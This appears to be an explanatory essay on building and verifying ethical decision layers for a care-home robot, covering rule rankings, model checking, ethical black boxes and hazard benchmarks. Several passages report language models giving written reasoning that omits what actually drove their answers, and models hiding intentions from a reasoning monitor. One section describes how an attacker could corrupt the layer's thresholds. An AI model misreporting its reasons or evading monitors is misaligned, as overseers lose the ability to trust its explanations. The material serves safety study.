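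In the trials, an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, had to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other e-pucks played people who headed for the hole but turned aside if something blocked their way. With one "person" in danger, the robot diverted it in every run. With two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Dennis and colleagues don't report the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how precise these percentages are.

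They attribute the variation to noise and starting conditions, including which "person" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both. Lack of time explains well why the robot seldom saved both, but less well why it so often saved neither. If it had ignored one of them, it would have faced much the same task it always completed when there was only one.

A likely explanation is that the robot dithered between the two people. Suppose it has time to reach only one. Whichever person it chooses ends up in a collision and the other in the hole, for a total score of 14. Carrying on with its task would score 20, which is worse, but the two rescues tie. The 2014 robot instead used a weighted sum of distances and dangers, which would seldom tie exactly. A near-tie is just as bad, because a little measurement noise can reverse the order from one moment to the next.

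A robot that keeps switching between two people in danger can fail to save either. In a simple example, two people are three seconds from danger, one a metre to the robot's left and the other a metre to its right. The robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and reconsiders whom to help every second. If it picks one person and keeps going, it reaches them in two seconds. If noise makes it choose at random each time, it reaches someone in time only if its first two choices agree, so half the time it saves nobody.

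The remedy is to make the robot keep its current choice unless another is better by a clear margin. The margin needs testing, because too large a margin would keep the robot committed to a rescue that had already failed.

### Generating and comparing rescues

The system that Bremner and colleagues published in 2019 does not need the controller to list every option. Its ethical layer repeats four steps about once a second.

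1. The task layer proposes its usual tasks.
2. A simulator predicts where each task would take the robot and the person, and measures how close each of them would come to danger.
3. If every task leaves the person too close to danger, a planner adds three more. One is to meet the person at the earliest point on their path that the robot can reach in time, and the other two are to meet them further along.
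4. A decision module compares all the simulated tasks and passes on the best.

The decision module is a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions by explicit rules over its beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions. The rules follow Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which Bremner and colleagues chose because they are simple and well known, not because they are a good code of ethics. Given two tasks, the module prefers the one that puts the person in less danger. If the danger to the person is equal, it prefers the task that brings the robot closer to the objective a person has ordered. If the tasks are still equal, it prefers the one that keeps the robot farther from danger.

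Each comparison has a threshold beyond which any distance is good enough. If two tasks both leave the person at least 1.5 metres from danger, for example, they count as equally safe for her. Let $d_p$ be the person's distance from danger, $d_o$ the robot's distance from its ordered objective, and $d_r$ the robot's own distance from danger. With the thresholds from most of the experiments, the rule amounts to giving each task the list

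$$\big(\min(d_p,\,1.5),\ \ -\max(d_o,\,0.5),\ \ \min(d_r,\,1.5)\big)$$

and comparing the lists as a dictionary orders words. The task with the larger first number wins, and later numbers matter only when the earlier ones are equal.

Suppose the resident asks the care-flat robot to fetch her tea from the kitchen counter, then sets off for the kitchen herself. There is water on the floor, which could harm her and damage the robot's motors. The simulator predicts these distances in metres.

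| Task | Resident from the water | Robot from the counter | Robot from the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the tea as ordered | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Meet her in the hallway | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Meet her at the kitchen door | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The module immediately rejects fetching the tea because that would let her walk into the water. The other two tasks tie because both keep her more than 1.5 metres away from it. The module then chooses the kitchen door because it is closer to the counter, even though going there brings the robot closer to the water. If she had given no order, the module would ignore the distance to the counter and choose the hallway, which is less dangerous for the robot.

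This calculation follows Bremner and colleagues' prose, because the inequalities in their Definition 3 reverse the comparison. In the prose, a task is preferable if the alternative leaves the person closer to danger. Under the inequalities, the robot would choose the task that leaves her closer, and so would fetch the tea. This is almost certainly a slip in the notation, since the robots in the experiments behaved as the prose describes.

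The thresholds are meant to keep small changes in sensor readings from having too great an effect, and they work as long as both distances are comfortably above the threshold. But if the predicted distance at the kitchen door fell from 1.6 to 1.49 metres, the robot would choose the hallway because of a one-centimetre difference, however inconvenient the hallway was in other ways. A robot whose predictions hovered around 1.5 metres could switch between the two every second, so this rule also needs a margin for switching.

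When all three comparisons tie, the module's choice depends on how close the person is to danger. If she is close, it chooses the shorter walk for the robot, because a two-legged robot may fall on the way. If she is still far from danger, it chooses the meeting point where the robot would wait longest for her, which allows for errors in the predicted travel times.

### Trials with two humanoid robots

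Bremner and colleagues tested the layer with two small humanoid robots, called NAOs. One ran the ethical layer and the other played the person. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two objects, A and B. The researchers had designated A as dangerous. Four cameras tracked everything 30 times a second. The paper shows one trial for each of five conditions.

| "Person" | Robot's objective | What the robot did |
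|---|---|---|
| Stood still | A, without an order | Went to B |
| Stood still | A, on the person's order | Went to A |
| Walked towards A | B, without an order | Stopped the person, then went to B |
| Walked towards A | A, on the person's order | Stopped the person, then went to A |
| Walked towards A, with the further rules in use | B, without an order | Stopped the person nearer to A, then went to B |

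The robot followed the ranking every time. It protected itself when nobody had given an order, accepted danger when the person ordered it to, and put off an order when the person was in danger. In the third trial, the simulator's travel times were wrong, so the robot arrived from the side instead of directly in front. It still succeeded because it kept revising its meeting point. In the fifth trial, it chose a point that gave it longer to wait and stood directly in the person's path. This is some evidence for the rule about waiting, although the researchers had also reduced the danger thresholds to 1 metre for that trial.

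Bremner and colleagues say that each trial is representative of several with the same settings, but they don't give a success rate, so the trials show that the mechanism works but not how often it would save someone. The trials also involved only one person in danger, so they don't show whether the new layer would do better than the consequence engine when two people are in danger.

The speeds were far lower than in a flat. The NAO that played the person walked at 2 centimetres per second, so it moved only 2 centimetres between decisions. In one second, the resident with her frame would cover 40 centimetres and the plumber 1.6 metres. The rescuer walked at 4 centimetres per second, twice as fast as the "person". The care-flat robot, with a top speed of 1 metre per second, could overtake the resident but not the plumber.

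### Ranked principles as a last resort

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built an ethical policy into how a BDI agent chooses between plans. According to Bremner and colleagues, this work assumes that the agent behaves ethically in normal operation, and the agent invokes the policy only when an unexpected event forces it to find a new plan.

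Dennis explains in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* how the policy compares plans. Designers rank concerns from most to least serious, such as killing, then stealing, then lying. A plan that violates a concern is worse than one that violates none. If both plans violate concerns, the agent ignores the violations they share, and the plan with the more serious remaining violation is worse. If their most serious remaining violations are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse.

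Her example is an unmanned aircraft with three options. Turning left would damage the aircraft and some airport hardware. Turning right would damage the aircraft and risk hitting people. Continuing would risk a collision with a manned aircraft. Both turns damage the aircraft, so the choice between them depends on the other harms, and damaging hardware is less serious than endangering people. Turning left is also better than continuing, so the aircraft turns left.

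People can follow this reasoning easily, but it does not account for probability. A one-in-a-million risk of hitting someone would violate the same concern as a near certainty. In the care flat, the robot might refuse to carry tea past a sleeping visitor because there is always some chance of scalding them. Dennis lists as an open question how ethical reasoning should deal with risk and uncertainty.

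A robot that uses the policy only as a last resort must also recognise an emergency. It cannot distinguish the resident's walk to the kitchen from any other unless something is already checking what lies ahead of her.

### Weighing norms by probability

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, do take probability into account. They write each norm as a temporal-logic formula and give it a weight. A Markov decision process, which is a model that gives the probability of every result of every action, describes the robot's surroundings. At each step, the robot chooses an action and also decides which norms to keep and which to suspend. Suspending a norm costs its weight, and later costs count for slightly less than earlier ones. If $c_t$ is the total weight of the norms that the robot suspends at step $t$, the cost of a run is

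$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t, \qquad \gamma = 0.99,$$

and the robot looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected cost.

The researchers tested this with a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms. The norm of keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not interrupting people 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and preventing injury 40,000. When cleaning was its only norm, the robot cleaned as long as it could and then left the dirt for a while to recharge, which was better than running out of power and never cleaning again. The other scenarios involved conflicts between norms.

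| Situation | What the robot chose | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but will dry by itself | Wait three steps | 2.97 | Vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | Vacuum it | 200 | Leave it for even one step | At least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, with the person probably on the phone | Interrupt with a warning, then leave the glass | 103.96 | Vacuum it | 200 |

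The figure of 5,001 combines one step of dirty floor with a 12.5 per cent chance that the person walks into the glass: $1 + 0.125 \times 40{,}000$. In the last scenario, the robot takes one step to reach the person, who has an 80 per cent chance of still being on the phone, and it then gives up cleaning for good:

$$5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96.$$

These choices are sensible, but the last one depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which has little to do with ethics. Kasenberg and Scheutz include $\gamma$ to keep the total cost finite, and they concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable. If $\gamma$ were 0.995, the cost of giving up cleaning would be 200 instead of 100, the total would be 203.98, and the robot would damage itself by vacuuming the glass.

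Weights also permit trades that many people would reject. With these values, the robot would rather take a single 0.2 per cent risk of injuring someone, with a penalty of 80, than stop cleaning for ever, with a penalty of 100. Bremner and colleagues' strict order rules out such a trade below its threshold. But it treats anything beyond the threshold as perfectly safe, so whoever sets the threshold also decides, less visibly, how much risk is acceptable.

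The method would be hard to use in a flat. It assumes that the robot knows the probability of every result of its actions, and nobody knows those probabilities when a child is visiting. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, because each norm can be kept or suspended. Four norms have 16 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion.

### Enforcing rules that designers have already reconciled

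Another approach is to settle conflicts before deployment and have the robot look up the answer. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, from April 2026, does this with SLEEC rules. Its example robot helps patients with diabetes to exercise and follow a diet in a rehabilitation centre. A separate program, the enforcer, monitors the conditions in nine rules. When a rule's condition is met, the enforcer checks the exceptions to determine the right response, then has the robot carry it out instead of its planned task.

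Under one rule, when a patient stops exercising, the robot normally waits a minute and then shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them, and if it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do. If they have a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The enforcer gave the expected response in all 750 randomly generated situations. It took 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104, much less than the one second between the NAO's decisions. The rule engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it was still under 300 milliseconds for sets of about 300 clauses.

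A perfect score means the program applied the rules as written. The expected responses came from the same interpretation of the rules, and the tests supplied the conditions directly, so the robot never had to judge whether someone was in pain. The example rule also ran on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype does not yet handle deadlines or delays.

The enforcer is fast partly because it has little to decide. The designers have removed conflicts between rules in advance, so it only has to find the right exception. It does not simulate what will happen next, and it has no general way to rank two duties whose conflict nobody foresaw. Switching tasks can also take time, because the robot first has to reach a state in which it can switch safely. A robot pouring tea in a care flat would need to put the pot down before it could respond.

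For the care-flat robot, it is probably best to enforce explicit rules where the family has agreed on an answer, and to use a strict comparison like Bremner and colleagues' for rescues that no rule covers. Weights are better suited to low-stakes conflicts, such as whether to interrupt a phone call to say the tea is ready.

### Reasonable values that combine badly

Agreeing on values beforehand does not guarantee good decisions. Dennis gives the example of a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. People's safety has a value of 10, while turning on the lights and making people leave the house each have a value of −1. The home follows the principle of double effect, which permits an action only if its good consequences outweigh the bad and none of the bad ones is intended.

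A fire breaks out at night. If the home turns on the lights and sounds the alarm, people will see the way out, leave and be safe. The total value is at least $10 - 1 - 1 = 8$, so the good outweighs the bad. But people become safe by leaving, so the home would intend them to leave. Because leaving has a negative value, the principle forbids the evacuation.

Most householders would accept each of these numbers, since people generally dislike being sent out of the house. This supports the argument in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) that eliciting values from stakeholders is not enough to guarantee that a machine ethics system is correct. One fix is to let the values change with the context, though designers still have to anticipate the relevant contexts. Dennis describes specifications that pair a condition, such as a fire, with an update to the values, so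 that leaving could stop counting as bad while the house is burning.

### Wrong predictions

A rescue depends on an accurate forecast of what the person will do. Bremner and colleagues' simulator models the person as walking in a straight line to an object, and treats the object closest to that line as their goal. That assumption held for the NAO because the researchers had programmed it to walk that way. But the resident may be heading for the fridge, or may turn back because she has forgotten her glasses. The robot would then block her for no reason, or fail to notice that she was walking into danger.

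The forecast can also come too late. Dennis and colleagues recreated the consequence engine in a small simulated grid, where the robot could not detect that people were in danger until they had moved. By then the robot had made its own first move, and in some runs the hole lay between it and one of the people, so it could no longer reach that person in a straight line without falling in.

Even a correct forecast may not lead to a safe rescue. The NAO robot that played the person stopped whenever the other robot came within half a metre. But the resident might not notice a low robot base rolling into her path, and if she did, stopping suddenly with a walking frame could make her fall.

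The simulator also has to include the robot's own safety filter. Suppose the simulator predicts that the robot can reach the kitchen door at 1 metre per second, but the filter slows the base as the robot approaches the person it is trying to protect. The robot arrives late because it chose a rescue it could not perform. Bremner and colleagues simulated their robot's collision avoidance for this reason. A designer who later adds a stricter filter has to update the simulator.

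### When the robot overrules the person

The simulator also assumes that the person doesn't know which objects are dangerous. The robot would block the resident's path even if she knew the floor was wet and was on her way to mop it. Telling it to move would not help, because it ranks obedience below her safety.

The rules for the rehabilitation robot are more deliberately paternalistic. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat, unless their blood sugar is low. If they want something that is not on their diet, it explains why they should follow the diet and normally serves the prescribed meal anyway. The researchers record both as a loss of autonomy and dignity. The rules may be acceptable in a centre where patients have signed up for a strict programme, but in the resident's own kitchen they would let the robot decide whether the resident can have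 the fourth glass of wine.

Warning a person is often better than physically intervening. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot tells the person about the glass and lets them decide where to walk. The care-flat robot could likewise say "the kitchen floor is wet" while there is still time, and physically block the resident only if she seems not to have heard or is too confused to understand. The designers would have to add speech to the planner's options, since the 2019 planner generates only places to stand. They would also need a rule that lets the resident send the robot away.

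### Turning the layer against people

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, who designed an earlier version of the 2019 layer, have pointed out that such a layer is easy to repurpose for harm. To protect the resident, the robot has to know what can hurt her, predict where she is going and plan how to influence her, which are the same abilities someone would need to hurt her.

The error in Definition 3 shows how small a change could make the robot harmful. A program that followed the printed inequalities would choose the task that left the person closest to danger. An attacker could also cause harm without reversing the inequalities, by setting the threshold for danger to the person to zero. Every task would then count as equally safe for her, and the robot would fetch the tea while she walked into the water, although its behaviour would look normal until someone needed help.

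A corrupted veto is less dangerous than a corrupted planner. A governor with its test reversed would approve harmful proposals but could not devise new ones, whereas a planner could. Giving robots the ability to start a rescue brings this added risk, so designers should protect the ranking and the thresholds at least as carefully as the brakes. A separate safety filter limits the damage because it would still prevent a corrupted ethical layer from driving the base into the resident, though it would not make the robot warn her about the floor.

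## Verifying and justifying the robot's choices

Protecting the ethical layer from tampering is worthwhile only if its program ranks tasks correctly. The trials with the NAO robots covered five situations, fewer than the care-flat robot would face in a day. But the module that compares tasks is small and follows explicit rules, so a computer can check what the module does in every situation it can represent.

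### Trying every input

Model checking automatically explores every execution of a model to see whether a property always holds, which for a BDI agent amounts to exhaustive testing.

1. The designers list the facts the agent can receive from outside, such as "the person is close to danger" or "meeting her in the hallway is safer for her than fetching the tea".
2. The checker supplies one combination of these facts and runs the agent's rules.
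3. When the run ends, or reaches a state the checker has already examined, the checker goes back to the last point at which the agent received information and supplies a different combination.
4. It continues until it has tried them all, testing the property throughout.

One such property is that the agent never selects a task it believes endangers the person when a safer one exists. With $B$ for "the agent believes", the designers can write this for any two tasks as

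$$G\big(B\,\text{selected}(t_1) \to \neg B\,\text{safer}(t_2, t_1)\big),$$

where $\text{safer}(t_2, t_1)$ means that $t_2$ leaves the person in less danger than $t_1$.

Suppose the care-flat robot can fetch the tea, meet the resident in the hallway or meet her at the kitchen door. If the robot compares each of the three pairs of tasks on four measures, with a yes-or-no answer to each comparison, the agent receives $3 \times 4 = 12$ facts, which have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations. Many of these are impossible. On a single measure, the three answers have eight combinations, but two are circular, such as the hallway being better than the door, the door better than fetching the tea, and fetching the tea better than the hallway. Removing these leaves six combinations per measure, one for each ranking of the tasks, and $6^4 = 1{,}296$ in total.

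The real module has more cases to check because three of its measures allow ties. Each pair of tasks has $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 54$ possible results, and three pairs together have $54^3 = 157{,}464$. Both numbers double because the agent may or may not believe the person is close to danger.

### What the checker proved about the 2019 layer

Bremner and colleagues verified three properties of their decision module, one for each of Asimov's laws, for cases where a person has given the robot an order.

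- If the module selects a task that puts the person in significant danger, the alternative would put them in greater danger.
- If it selects a task that leaves the robot farther from its ordered objective, the alternative would put the person in more danger.
- If it selects a task that puts the robot in more danger, the alternative would either leave the robot farther from its objective or put the person in more danger.

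With two tasks, the checker confirmed each property in under a minute. With three, the model grew so large that the researchers stopped the checker after a week. They also tried to prove that the module always selects a task, but the checker quickly found a counterexample in which the comparisons formed a cycle, so no task was best and the module selected nothing.

The module's comparisons between tasks must be antisymmetric (two tasks can't each be better than the other) and transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). Once the researchers set the checker to assume both properties, it had fewer combinations to try and could finish.

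| Property | Two tasks, no assumptions | Three tasks, with the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Person's safety | 43 seconds | 64 hours |
| Obedience | 48 seconds | 73 hours |
| Robot's own safety | 52 seconds | 76 hours |
| Some task is always selected | Not reported | About 3 days |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

The assumptions are reasonable for this module, since ranking tasks by lists of numbers in dictionary order cannot produce a cycle of preferences. But a small change to the program could make them false. For example, a designer might try to stop the robot switching back and forth between tasks by treating distances within 20 centimetres of each other as equal. Suppose tasks A, B and C would leave the resident 1.0, 1.15 and 1.3 metres from the water, and A is the most convenient for the robot's errand and C the least. A ties with B on safety and wins on convenience, and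 B beats C in the same way. But C beats A because it leaves her 30 centimetres farther from the water. The robot then has no best task and would do nothing while she walked towards the water. The designer can avoid this by letting the module pick its best task as before and applying the margin only when deciding whether to abandon the current one.

Another gap is that Bremner and colleagues assume no two tasks ever score the same on any measure. The published rule selects a task only if it beats every other, so two tasks that tied on every measure would also leave the robot with no task selected. A fixed order for breaking ties would solve this.

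The researchers consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three at a time, but in the rescue trials the module compared five. This probably doesn't matter, because the selected task has to beat each of the others separately and the three safety properties only concern pairs, so they should hold for any number of tasks. However, this argument only covers the rule and doesn't verify the program with five tasks.

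A more important limit is that the checker never calculates distances. It supplies the result of each comparison, such as "the hallway is safer", and tests what the rules do with it. If a programmer had reversed the inequality that compares two distances, the module would choose the more dangerous task and the verification would still succeed, so that part of the program needs its own proof or tests. The designers also have to read the properties carefully, because the checker proves only the formula they give it. In the paper, the printed formulas for the first and third laws don't match their English explanations, although this is probably another slip in the notation.

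### Acting for the right reasons

Bremner and colleagues verify the module's choices, not their outcomes, because nobody can predict everything that will happen in the real world. Even for the small simulated grid of 2015, Dennis and colleagues could not prove that the people never fell into the hole, since the hole sometimes blocked the robot's way to them. They proved instead that if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen in. In 2016, Dennis and colleagues likewise claimed that a verified agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

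Formal verification can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing. "Right" here means following the code of ethics that the designers supplied. Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's laws only as a test case, so their proof does not show that the robot's reasons were good.

The result is still useful because it covers combinations of beliefs that nobody would think to test, and it narrows the search after an accident. If the resident slips on a wet floor that the robot believed was dry, investigators can set the verified rules aside and examine the camera, the prediction of her path and the code that compares distances.

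It does nothing, however, to make the belief true. Suppose that when the resident heads for spilled water, the camera misses the water at most 5 per cent of the time, the simulator misjudges her path at most 10 per cent of the time, and the robot arrives late at most 3 per cent of the time. If nothing else can go wrong, the rescue fails in at most

$$5 + 10 + 3 = 18 \text{ per cent of cases,}$$

whether or not the failures are connected. The verified choice adds nothing to that total and takes nothing away from it.

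The designers therefore need evidence for each belief that the verified properties mention, collected in conditions like those in the flat. They can also allow for known errors in the comparison. In the earlier example, meeting the resident at the kitchen door was predicted to keep her 1.6 metres from the water, just above the 1.5-metre threshold. If predictions can be wrong by 0.15 metres, she might come within 1.45 metres. Raising the threshold to 1.65 metres allows for the error, and the robot then chooses the hallway. The designers still need to test the physical robot. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for removing space debris whose requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation until experiments on a physical testbed revealed the hardware's limitations.

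Some false beliefs are also the designers' fault. We would not excuse a carer who said she thought the floor was dry if she had never looked. A robot that last saw the kitchen an hour ago could act on an equally poor belief and still satisfy every property above. The designers can add a property that the robot never enters the kitchen with a hot drink unless it has checked the floor within the last few seconds. This property is as easy to model-check as the others, and it makes the robot less likely to have the right reasons only by accident.

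### Logs, explanations and justifications

After the robot refuses to open the curtains, the resident, her daughter and an investigator may all ask why, and they need different answers. A log records what the robot sensed, decided and did. An explanation identifies what led to the decision, in terms the listener can follow. A justification is an argument that the decision was right, including a defence of the rule behind it. "I left them closed because I thought you were undressed" may be a true explanation even if the rule is bad.

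In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft standard that counts both logs and explanations as transparency. It defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and meaningful to the person receiving it. The working group debated whether a log is enough. An explanation is easier to use, but it contains the system's interpretation of events, which can be biased or wrong. IEEE (2022) published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021.

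The standard sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The table abbreviates the draft's levels of robot transparency for two of these groups.

| Level | Users get | Investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
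| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if ...?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, but those for users are not. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so a manufacturer could truthfully claim compliance for a robot that comes with nothing more than a manual. Winfield and colleagues call such a bare claim misleading. They judge level 3 for investigators sufficient for an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. The care-flat robot needs level 4, because a record that it left the curtains closed does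 not show whether it was protecting the resident's privacy or had a jammed gripper. Event recorders in early driverless cars had the same limitation, showing what went wrong but not why, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

### The ethical black box

An ethical black box is a robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Charisi and colleagues want it to record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning, so that investigators can find out why it made a wrong decision. The one in Bremner and colleagues' robot does this by storing, at every cycle, the positions of the robots and objects, the tasks considered, each task's scores, the agent's beliefs, the rule that fired and the task selected.

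*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a common format for the box's records. One record identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, another summarises what the box contains, and the rest describe the robot's operation. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. This restriction conflicts with using the box to answer "why did you just do that?", because the robot would have to read from it. The robot could instead read a separate copy of its recent decisions.

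The draft format has an optional field for a decision and its reason, and the reason may be left blank, so a robot could follow the format without recording any reasons. The box also overwrites its oldest records when it is full. By default it stores movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, so a box with room for 400 records would cover about 13 minutes. If the daughter complained the next day, the record of the curtain decision would be gone. The designers should store decisions separately and keep them for weeks, or longer if the law requires it.

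Here is a possible entry for the care-flat robot, without housekeeping fields such as the checksum. It uses the draft's field names, including "sysX", which manufacturers can define.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| ebbD, ebbT (date and time) | 2026:10:07, 08:12:31:400 |
| txtC (command) | Open the curtains |
| sysX 01 (belief) | Dressed: 0.40, threshold 0.80; image 0.3 seconds old |
| sysX 02 (belief) | Distress: 0.20, threshold 0.60 |
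| sysX 03 (rule) | Curtain rule, version 3, agreed with resident 2026:09:03; exception "undressed" true, exception "highly distressed" false |
| decC (decision and reason) | 0412: keep closed and explain; resident judged undressed and not highly distressed |
| txtR (reply) | "I've left the curtains closed because I don't think you're dressed. Shall I ask again in a few minutes?" |

The reply explains the decision and refers to the agreed rule. The justification is in the records of how the resident and her family settled on that rule. An investigator can also apply the rule again to the two beliefs and the request to check that it produces the same decision. If it does not, either the program or the log is faulty.

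The entry deliberately leaves out the camera image. Nobody can check whether the score of 0.40 was right without it, but storing a photograph of the resident half-dressed would invade her privacy. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with privacy. A compromise is to record the names of the garments the robot recognised, in this case "T-shirt", which the resident can confirm or dispute from memory.

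### Reasons written by a language model

Even in this entry, the explicit reasons go back only as far as the score, because a neural network judged what she was wearing. If a language model also makes the decision, there is no rule to replay. The model can still explain its decision fluently, and many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but in either case the text may not reflect what caused the decision.

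In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In the flat, a model might keep the curtains closed because it overheard the daughter complain about the neighbours, and then write only about the resident's clothes, which would be a good reason but not the one that determined its choice.

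Inconsistencies also appear without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions like "is X bigger than Y?" and "is Y bigger than X?". Some models gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened at rates from 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. If a robot comparing rescues answered "yes" to both questions, it would violate antisymmetry, which the 2019 proof requires.

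A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model cannot solve the problem without writing out the steps. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models then have difficulty hiding their intentions from a monitor that reads the reasoning. But judging whether someone is dressed doesn't require a long calculation, so the written reasons for the curtain decision are among those that deserve the least trust.

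All three studies used models that have since been replaced, and none involved a robot, so their figures don't predict how often the care-flat robot would misreport its reasons. Its designers can measure this by changing one fact at a time, such as whether the resident is dressed or what the daughter has said, and checking whether the decision and the stated reason change together. They should do this before the family relies on the explanations, because Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

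A language model can still help put a logged reason into plain words. If the resident asks why the curtains are closed, the robot can give the model a copy of the log entry and have it write the reply. The model might misstate the reason, so the box should store the robot's spoken reply next to the decision code, where the resident's daughter can compare the two.

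## Using foundation models to judge physical danger

Developers also use language models to judge whether an action is dangerous, which is harder than rewording log entries. For this they use foundation models, large neural networks that learn from broad collections of text and images and can serve many purposes. Developers choose these models for their broad coverage of hazards. A reviewer would need about eight years to go through every pair of objects in the care flat, whereas a foundation model has processed descriptions of more household accidents than any design team could list.

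*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) gives examples of what a list of safety rules for robots would have to contain. A soft toy must not go on a hot stove, a guest with a nut allergy must not get peanuts, and a wine glass must stay upright while it is carried to the table. Nearly every adult knows these things, which is partly why nobody writes them all down. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) reports that more than half of preventable deaths in the United States typically happen at home. Designers can write rules about the common causes, such as falls and burns, but hospital records also contain unusual cases that those rules would not cover, such as a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

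### Robot constitutions

Foundation models have made it possible to give robots rules written in English. In 2009, roboticists who were asked about building Asimov's laws into robots objected that nobody could program laws written in English. A robot constitution is a set of natural-language rules that developers place at the start of a model's prompt. Before the robot acts, the model receives the constitution, a camera image, a description of the situation and the proposed instruction, and outputs whether the instruction violates the rules. In one of Sermanet and colleagues' examples, the instruction is to leave a kitchen unattended with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified this as a violation, cited the rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

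Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models write most of the rules. They started with harmless pictures of homes and offices. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make a scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and rules against the bad ones. The contexts matter because the same action can be right for one robot and wrong for another. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

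The same process produced the questions for ASIMOV, a benchmark that DeepMind released in March 2025. Its main score, which the researchers call alignment, measures how often a model agrees with human raters about whether an instruction is undesirable. Automatically amending one generated constitution raised its score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best generated constitution scored 84.3 per cent, higher than human-written constitutions or using no constitution.

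The amendments cut disagreement from nearly a third of the answers to about a fifth. The resulting score of 80.6 per cent does not measure how safe a robot is, because no robot moves in this test and "undesirable" covers people's preferences as well as injuries. Models with opposite faults can also get the same score. If half of a test's 100 instructions are dangerous, a model that approves 16 dangerous instructions and a model that refuses 16 harmless ones both score 84 per cent, but in the flat the first would scald people and the second would often fail to bring the tea.

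Very short, general constitutions rely more on the underlying model's good judgement, and Sermanet and colleagues found that long, prescriptive ones were more robust when that model was adversarial or compromised. They don't recommend one constitution for every robot, since laws and customs differ, and they value the format because people can read and change the rules. The resident's family could read theirs, but they would find it harder to predict its effect, because the model interprets "hot", "near" and "a child" afresh each time, whereas a SLEEC rule defines those terms in advance.

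### What ASIMOV-2.0 found

In September 2025, Jindal and colleagues, also at DeepMind, released a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. Its injury scenarios are based on reports from about 100 American hospitals, and five people labeled each text and video. The results below are for the large models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Material | Items | What the model had to do | Result |
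|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | 319 | Choose the likeliest injury from four | 92.3% correct on average |
| Written scenarios with an action | The same 319 | Judge how the action changes the risk | 74% for the best model |
| Generated videos, 5 to 10 seconds long | 287 | Recognise the risk from the pictures | 27% below text for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% below for GPT-5 |
| Images with a stated limit on the robot | 164 | Point only to objects within the limit | Limit broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

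The 92.3 per cent figure for text is the least relevant to the care-flat robot, which gets video. A sentence such as "the boy has a pill in his mouth" already states what is difficult to perceive. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less accuracy on video than the other models did. It had also helped to generate the material, which may have favoured it, although human raters decided the correct answers.

A robot must also react to a danger in time. On one question, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury. Its answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and the plumber walks 1.2 metres in that time. The question is also easier than the robot's real problem, because a clip that includes the accident shows what the danger led to.

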